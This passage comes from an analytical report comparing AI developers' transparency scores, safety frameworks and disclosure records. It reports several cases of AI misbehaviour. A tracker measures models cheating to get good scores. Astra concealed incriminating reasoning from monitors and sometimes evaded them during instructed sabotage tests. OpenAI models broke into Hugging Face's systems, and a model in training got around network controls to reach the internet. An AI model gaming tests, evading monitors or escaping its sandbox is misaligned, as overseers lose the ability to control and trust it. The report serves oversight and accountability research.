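| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers collected information on six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the researchers asking companies to write reports for the index, rather than from a change in what companies published on their own. The companies used these reports to publish new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which was a real gain for readers.

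The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers also changed the indicators. They added indicators on how companies acquire data, how customers use the models and how companies monitor the models after release. They kept only one indicator from the earlier editions in the group on a model's impact. They also made several indicators harder to meet, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

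The 2025 edition was also the first to include Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, and the last two scored 14 each. Without those two, the average would have been about 45.5, still well below the earlier average of 58. In October 2026 the Brazilian magazine Exame was still using the 2025 edition, and in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) it warned readers to treat the fall with care because the criteria had changed.

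Some companies did become less open. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, but in 2025 none of them. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. To find out how much of the drop in scores was due to the companies' behaviour, someone would have to score the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators.

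Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher in 2025. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all wrote one, and the three lowest, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, did not. This may be partly because open companies are more willing to write a report. But a company that knows the indicators can also address each one directly, while outside researchers may miss a relevant sentence in an obscure document. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in. Writing a report is not a decisive advantage, since Anthropic submitted none and still satisfied almost every indicator that OpenAI did, plus others.

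Most of the index has little to do with catastrophic risk. It includes indicators on water consumption, the pay of data workers and the number of monthly users. Only 15 of the 100 indicators are in the groups on risks and risk mitigation, although a few others, such as those on incident reporting, are also relevant. IBM's record score of 95 is good evidence that the company is open about its business, but little evidence of whether its models are dangerous.

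Wan and colleagues' findings on safety testing were much like those of Reed and colleagues. Companies usually disclosed that they had evaluated risks, but often gave too little detail for others to repeat the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

There is little evidence from 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on outside audits as inconsistent, even from a single developer, and cites analyses that found a decline in the quality of reporting. Such a decline could be consistent with the impression that reports are becoming more detailed, because a developer can write more about its own biology tests while writing less about what outsiders found.

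### Grades for safety as well as openness

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. It is broader than the Stanford index because it covers how safely a company behaves as well as how much it discloses.

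Seven outside experts assigned the grades using evidence the institute had collected up to June 3, so the grades don't reflect the system cards for Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Each expert graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. The table compares the results with the groups in the Stanford index, which scored Google and Alibaba as whole companies.

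| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Information sharing | Stanford group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | Middle |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | Middle |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | Middle |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Middle |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | Middle |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Bottom |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | Middle |
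| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | Bottom |

Every company except Meta got a better grade for information sharing than it did overall, and Meta's two grades were the same. Grades were worst for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The best was a D+, and six companies failed. Because all six areas count equally, these low grades lowered the overall grades of companies that disclose a fair amount.

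The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group. In 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in October 2025 it organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could be very open about its testing and still reasonably decline to do either.

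The grades still have some value, because the institute published the evidence and survey responses and left the scoring to the experts. However, it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is large compared with the disagreement among the experts. So few experts grade each area that one unusually harsh or generous grader could change the result a lot.

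Answering the survey may have raised companies' scores, the same problem as with the reports that companies wrote for Stanford. The five companies that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also received the five highest scores. The effect can't be very large in every case, since Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer. More basically, the Future of Life Institute admits that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about good ones. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

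### Why the rankings disagree

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation measures. About 65% covered safety evaluation, though often superficially. Roughly 60% covered bias and fairness, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how far anyone can explain the model's inner workings.

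These figures show what developers tend to write when safety sections are optional, but they should not be taken to describe OpenAI or Anthropic, because most model cards on Hugging Face are much more modest than a frontier developer's system card. A larger study, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found something similar among the 500 most-downloaded models with publicly available weights in January 2026. Almost all had a card, and 75.2% of them had some safety content, but this was often a general warning that the model might produce harmful material. How thoroughly a model was documented depended on who developed it, while its popularity explained less than 1% of the variation.

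Mamirov and colleagues also built an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models. For each item on a list, the system searches the web, and three language models classify the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, with the majority classification used. xAI scored around 80%, among the leading companies, whereas Stanford had given it 14 out of 100.

The weights explain some of the gap. Safety evaluation, critical risks and risk mitigation make up 49 of the 100 points in the Atlas. In the Stanford index, risks and mitigations account for 15 points, plus a few for related indicators elsewhere. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, which carry a lot of weight in the Atlas. The Stanford index gives much more weight to data sources and computing power.

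The standard of proof differs too. The Atlas uses language models to check only whether a passage is substantive and specific, while Stanford's researchers wrote detailed notes on what would satisfy each indicator. Three language models can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people. The Atlas paper also describes a scoring scheme with 23 subsections but lists 36 in its table, so it is hard to tell exactly what the system scored. Stanford's result for xAI is the more reliable measure of openness in general, though neither result is a good measure of safety.

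The Future of Life Institute's F for xAI also depends on whether the practices the company describes are any good. The institute criticizes xAI for having no data on whether its models can carry out AI research, and for not linking its thresholds to release decisions. A company could be fully open about both faults, and would then deserve a high score for disclosure but a low one for safety.

### What a like-for-like comparison would need

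To rank two developers' models by their scores on the same virology test, a reader would need to know that both developers had used the same questions and answer format and had treated refusals the same way. The treatment of refusals alone made a large difference to one of Astra's scores. The developers would also need to give their models similar tools, the same number of attempts and a similar amount of computing time, and say which safeguards were active.

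Developers should also report the margin of error. On a test with 33 questions, such as Anthropic's on biological weapons, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level. This calculation assumes the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, which is only roughly true. A ten-point difference between two models on such a test could easily be due to chance.

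The simplest way to meet most of these conditions is for one outside tester to test all the models. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two unfinished versions of GPT-5.5 and compared them with other leading models. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. On the tests of expert knowledge, GPT-5.5 was among the best models and beat every human expert score. SecureBio then tested OpenAI's next flagship, again with the filters off, and reported in *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that it surpassed all previously tested models on some of the benchmarks. Readers can learn more about the change between the two models from these two reports than from scores that different developers produced under their own rules.

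Two organizations launched broader comparisons in December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around the refusals. Gray Swan, which also tested Astra for OpenAI, launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one of them measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, came first on resistance to hidden malicious instructions. Even when the tests are identical, a model's ranking on one danger may be a poor guide to its ranking on another, or to how the company's other models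 rank.

These projects compare how models behave, but no outside test will reveal how a company decided to release a model. Developers would have to publish their reasoning in a common form. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that combines the report on a test, the data from each run and a description of the benchmark. This would make it easier to notice when two developers had used different versions of the same test.

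A fair comparison requires testing every model under the same conditions, but finding out how dangerous each model is may require different prompts and tools to bring out the most it can do. Developers could report results from both kinds of test, as they already report some tests with and without refusals. Readers could then use the results from standard conditions to see which models had improved, and compare each model's best result with a capability threshold.

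Safeguards are even harder to compare. The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether they work or how they differ between models. Anthropic and OpenAI both depend on such safeguards to release models they treat as dangerous in biology. Even a reader who knew exactly what each model could do without its safeguards couldn't tell which company's product would be more useful to someone trying to make a weapon.

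## What does a safety framework commit a developer to do?

In a safety framework, a developer promises that if a model reaches a certain capability, it will have certain safeguards in place before going further. The developer tries to decide what safeguards are needed before the model exists, because once it has a dangerous new model, it has strong commercial reasons to decide that its safeguards are good enough. The value of the promise depends on how precisely the developer defines the capability and the safeguards, who decides whether a model has met those definitions, and what happens if the safeguards aren't ready.

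*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a complete commitment would contain. The developer first states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses one measure of how dangerous a model is and another of how well its safeguards work. If the danger passes a set level, the safeguards must also reach a set level, or the developer pauses. The developer also explains why safeguards at that level keep the risk within its tolerance.

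As an example with invented numbers, a developer might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills thousands of people. It might then require its safeguards to block 99.9% of attempts to get dangerous help once a model scores 60% on a virology test. A critic could dispute any of these figures, but everyone would know what the developer had promised.

### The frameworks compared

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks are considerably looser than this. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) with version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

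| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with a threshold | Existing chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement (each has a High and a Critical level) |
| Safeguards | The company's own plans, alongside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry | At High, before release; at Critical, during development as well |
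| If the safeguards aren't ready | A promise to delay in some competitive situations only | No release at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate standards |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| What the company publishes | Regular risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals, and analyses of some unreleased models | Test results, safeguards and the reasons for release, for major deployments |

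The companies disagree about which dangers need a threshold. Anthropic has none for cybersecurity, where OpenAI first declared a model Critical. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has added manipulation and misalignment to its Frontier Safety Framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. A model extremely good at manipulating people could therefore trigger a response at Google DeepMind without reaching any threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI.

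Anthropic and OpenAI both set numerical thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling in the rate of progress. If better algorithms and more hardware together normally make training nine times more effective each year, doubling that rate would fit two years' progress into one, making training 81 times more effective.

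In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model would not meet this condition if AI was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stayed steady. AI could therefore produce most of the company's progress without crossing the threshold, unless it could also replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which steady progress would not show. It admits the threshold has been hard to define.

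The promised safeguards are mostly less exact than the thresholds. Anthropic's firmest promise is to keep its protections against existing chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as they are now. For novel weapons, it recommends that the industry protect models to roughly the fourth level of a five-level security scale from the think tank RAND. Its own plan does not include that level, but Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers. For misaligned AI, it plans only to report on the risk, although it expects to be able to meet its industry recommendations on that risk.

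OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It lists many possible measures, such as training models to refuse, monitoring users and restricting access, but says these are only examples. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the 2025 version, says the measures against misuse point in good directions but that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

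At both companies, management makes the final decision in ordinary cases. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. Someone has to make the final decision, but an advisory group appointed by the chief executive is a weak check on him.

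OpenAI's board is the stronger check there, as it can reverse a decision. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the board's Safety and Security Committee as "supposedly" having an effective right to halt a release. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally learn of a risk report after management has approved it. They must also approve the report if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

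Anthropic promises to publish more about models it hasn't released. If it decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. OpenAI's framework covers some agents that it deploys only internally, but its promise to publish results applies to "major deployments", which may not include these agents.

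### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI's cybersecurity levels are the best available test of what a threshold changes in practice, because its models have now reached both levels. A model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

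OpenAI expected its models to reach the High level in cybersecurity. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. By December, the company was planning as though every new model could reach that level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It first treated a model as High in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. That model's release led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

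Under the framework, OpenAI can still release a model rated High if it has secured the model and added safeguards against misuse. Before using the model internally on a large scale, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections with each launch after February. For GPT-5.6, for example, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse.

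The rule for Critical is much stricter on paper. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level, because such a model could be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. The framework lists attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure among the possible harms.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, it committed to slowing development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The company was already tightening its controls because other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage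 of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

By then, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Many Astra workloads were still on hold, but some training and testing had continued or resumed under the new controls. On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back. It declared Astra Critical on September 1 and released it two days later.

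It is debatable whether this counts as halting development. OpenAI slowed its work but stopped only parts of it. In its defence, it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and the work that continued had to meet stricter requirements. The framework requires OpenAI to specify the new standards, but not to publish them first or get anyone outside the company to agree to them.

OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document in August 2026, and no new version appears to have been published before OpenAI designated and released Astra. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI worked out what a Critical model required while it was deciding whether Astra met those requirements, which a framework is supposed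 to prevent. The 2025 essay said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high, but a model reached it less than 17 months after OpenAI published the definition.

The designation still led OpenAI to restrict access to Astra's hacking abilities and delay parts of its development and release by several weeks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists new protections, including encrypting saved copies of the model and requiring it to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. When Astra is used outside the company, a monitor now checks it whenever it uses tools and can stop actions that look unauthorized. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its hacking restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

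The monitors became less reliable. They partly depend on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors. OpenAI still judged the combined safeguards sufficient, partly because Astra violated security restrictions less often than Sol. The framework does not specify how much of an improvement in one safeguard makes up for a decline in another.

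In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI added safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and from there to release. It also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, and decided to train frontier models without live internet access.

### What twelve frameworks leave to the company

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI companies' risk management, have made the most detailed attempt to measure how much companies promise in these documents. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. They published each of the 780 scores with their reasoning, quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

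Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. This is the study's most useful figure, because a company cannot credibly call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. The gap between the combined best practices and the median company was largest in governance, where they scored 75% and 20%. In risk analysis the scores were 39% and 17%, so companies have less to learn from one another there.

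Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines severe harm in numbers of casualties and dollars but doesn't specify how low the probability of that harm must be. Two people could therefore agree about Astra's abilities and the strength of its safeguards but disagree about whether OpenAI had "sufficiently" minimized the risk, and nothing in the framework would settle the disagreement.

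Most of the companies also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues accept that such wording may be sensible while the technology is so uncertain. But a company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without ever pausing. Frameworks often didn't make clear who could veto a decision. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

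Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed. This is a serious weakness in an if-then commitment, because a new danger triggers no action unless the company has already listed it as a condition.

The scores measure written commitments, not conduct. A company could raise its score by promising more without acting more carefully, and a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. The researchers assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. They also used a standard that SaferAI had helped to develop. Siméon Campos, one of the study's six authors, was the lead author of the 2025 paper that proposed it. The standard draws on aviation, nuclear power and finance, which have had decades of accidents to learn from, so a score of 34% is not equivalent to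 a failing grade. The ranking and the gaps between companies are better evidence than the percentages.

The study also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so the 34% score applies to an earlier version.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Under its earlier policies, Anthropic's plans depended on its own safeguards, whatever other companies did. Its October 2024 revision restated the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. An earlier version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were already in place. Even then, the promise had some flexibility, because if Anthropic couldn't implement those safeguards immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels", and Anthropic would decide what was acceptable.

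Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended the unilateral commitment. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as reinforcing what had worked and making the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. In the policy itself, Anthropic explained the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stops while others continue, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

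Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor merely introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

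These promises to delay are narrow. A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that could help a well-funded team build a novel biological weapon, but couldn't automate research, would not trigger either promise. A close race in which even one competitor was careless would not trigger them either. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and outsiders will usually know less.

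Anthropic's new policy often replaces limits on what the company can do with requirements to explain its decisions. The company must state when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks from other companies' models. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because of what competitors are doing, it must publish its analysis of those competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to encourage regulation. Readers will therefore know more about why Anthropic continued, but will have less basis for predicting that it will stop.

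Stelling and colleagues set out the main objections to this approach before Anthropic adopted it. They argue that a framework should commit a company to pausing if it can't achieve the safeguards it needs. They also warn that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards can fall across the industry without any single company appearing to lower them. Companies can rely on a competitor's unconditional promise when they make their own, but a promise with exceptions for competition gives everyone a reason to wait.

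Anthropic is right that a pause by one company might do little good, and could do harm if the others were less careful. But its argument is mainly about stopping development, and the old pledge covered deployment too. A company can postpone a release while its researchers keep working on the model. It would lose sales that pay for research, but it would be much less likely than if it paused development to end up unable to study the most advanced systems. The case for dropping the pledge is therefore stronger for training than for release.

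Since 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Two companies that both followed this rule could not keep lowering their requirements in response to each other, because neither could become less protective than the other. But if a third company had promised nothing, its safeguards could still set a very low minimum for both.

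Companies can still pause without having promised to. In April, Anthropic added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it remained free to pause, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). In September, a model in training at OpenAI got around the company's network controls and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are good evidence that voluntary restraint is possible. But a commitment matters most when the company would rather continue, and these cases don't show what OpenAI would do if it thought a competitor was about to overtake it.

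### Which promises should a developer be able to change?

Some promises in early frameworks turned out to be poor ones. Anthropic required itself to run comprehensive evaluations every three months, but found that this led its teams to prioritize frequency over quality. Its first-year review reported that one round was three days late because staff were improving their methods. Anthropic had also promised to keep a six-fold safety margin in effective computing power below each threshold, then concluded that nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to calculate one. In both cases, keeping to the original wording would have taken effort without making anyone much safer.

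A developer can also find that it set a threshold at the wrong level. Anthropic once treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024, it decided that the level of ability it had specified didn't justify them, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. A company that could never make such changes would probably write vaguer promises.

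Other revisions are harder to assess because they made the company's obligations easier to meet. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of customers was the greater danger. In May 2026, it also reworded the CB-2 threshold in a way that made it harder to reach. Each change may have been correct, but a company that wanted fewer restrictions might have made the same changes.

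Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in the industry had weakened without a clear justification, and that without a record of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable adjustment from a weaker commitment. Anthropic documents its changes better than most developers. It publishes a log of changes with its reasons, keeps old versions online and requires board approval for each revision. But it amended its policy four times in the five months after version 3.0, so anyone holding the company to its promises has to check which ones are current.

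A developer could keep most of this flexibility and still be bound by its framework if it set the thresholds and required safeguards before testing a model, and applied any later relaxation only to the next model. It could make an exception to correct an error, as long as someone outside the company agreed that it was an error. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises this. Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy as late as the day it takes effect, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on both releases and changes to its framework.

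## Have developers disclosed on time, including when something went wrong?

A promise to publish is easier to check than a promise to pause, because anyone can see whether and when a document appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic had system cards ready for their big releases of early September 2026, an improvement on the industry's record in 2025. But a company can use a model for months before publishing its card on release day. AI agents also strayed onto other people's systems in 2026, and outsiders were the first to reveal two of the cases involving OpenAI.

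### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their promises. The eight commitments covered attacks on the company's own models to find flaws (red-teaming), information sharing, protection of model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated audio and images, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

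The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, and had to give a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers counted only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

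OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report its models' capabilities | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Join one that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Red-team for all the dangers on the White House's list | 2 |
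| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that required little sacrifice. Wang and colleagues point out that reporting what a model can do also advertises it. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium.

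Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the scores it lists.) They scored next lowest on rewards for reporting flaws, averaging 34.4%, with eight scoring zero. Silence about these rewards is strange, since a company that offers them has every reason to advertise them.

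A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its weights. Still, at least one company had published something relevant to each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably have said more without making their weights easier to steal.

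Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they don't make models that produce either. Meta got its point for protecting children because of two partnerships, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, which seems hard to avoid when the commitments are so vague.

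The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The first group to sign also scored much higher than the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the high-scoring companies may have promised roughly what they were already doing.

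These commitments set no date by which a company had to show what it had done, so no company could be late. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such a commitment, saying what they did about each part of it. This would have taken the signatories little effort and saved the researchers from searching through hundreds of documents to find out whether companies had kept their commitments.

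### Late frameworks and late system cards

Under the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies were to publish their safety frameworks before the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. By METR's count, eight of the twenty signatories still hadn't done so in December 2025. xAI published a draft just before the summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

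Only twelve of the twenty companies published frameworks, which is a poor record for a promise that only required them to write and publish a document. They had nine months to do it, and could set their own thresholds and choose their own safeguards. The twelve include most of the leading American developers, so the frameworks cover more of the frontier than the count suggests. But the eight missing frameworks suggest that companies may not keep a voluntary promise once they lose interest in it.

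Some developers also published system cards late or not at all in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but didn't publish a model card until about three weeks later because, it argued, the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later, in late August.

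Google and OpenAI both relied on definitions they controlled. OpenAI's has some merit, since a full safety report on every minor model would waste effort. Google's is harder to accept, because people were already using the model and calling a release experimental doesn't make it less capable. xAI's delay is the hardest to defend, because Grok 4 was one of the few models that Epoch AI put above California's computing threshold.

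The record for the second half of 2026 is better, at least for the two companies with the most complete evidence. Anthropic dated its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 September 1, the day it released Fable 5.1. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Only a limited set of organizations could use the model that day, and paying ChatGPT customers would get it in "the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Most users therefore had the card before the model. OpenAI had also warned nearly four weeks before the release that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

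Anthropic has published model cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI has published one for GPT-6.2. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns these documents into trading cards, includes Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark 1.3. A card's existence is weaker evidence of timely disclosure than its date, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 also got cards eventually. But these examples suggest that never publishing a card for a model, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, has become unusual at these companies.

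Even a card published on time comes too late to influence the release, because customers already have the model by the time an outside biologist or security researcher can read the developer's argument and find flaws in it. The developer could fix this by publishing the card a week or two before release. OpenAI's August warning about Astra shows that a company can disclose something substantive before it has finished testing.

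### What a release-day card misses

A developer's own staff normally use a new model before anyone else does, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. The gap has shortened since then, though its exact length is often unknown. An outside tester had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before release, but OpenAI may have been using it for longer. Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company officially announced the model on April 7.

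These weeks matter because an internal model can often do things that no customer's copy can. It may have access to the company's code, its training systems and the tests meant to detect dangerous models. Staff may also use versions without the usual refusals. Delaney and colleagues worry that the model might misbehave on its own, for instance by sabotaging safety research or the training of its successor, or that an employee might misuse or steal it. Either could happen well before the company has written a system card.

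They also expect the gap between internal and public models to widen again. A model that speeds up AI research is valuable to competitors, so a company that builds one has a reason to keep it to itself. Anthropic has no plans to release its Model 2, which is consistent with this expectation, though the company may have other reasons.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues propose a list of questions that developers should answer. They count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the company's own research, development or core infrastructure. This includes models that customers can also buy, which is sensible because selling a model doesn't make it safer to use internally.

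The questions fall into four categories. Charnock and colleagues accept that answering all of them would be a burden, and pick out four to answer first, one from each category.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Question to answer first |
|---|---|---|
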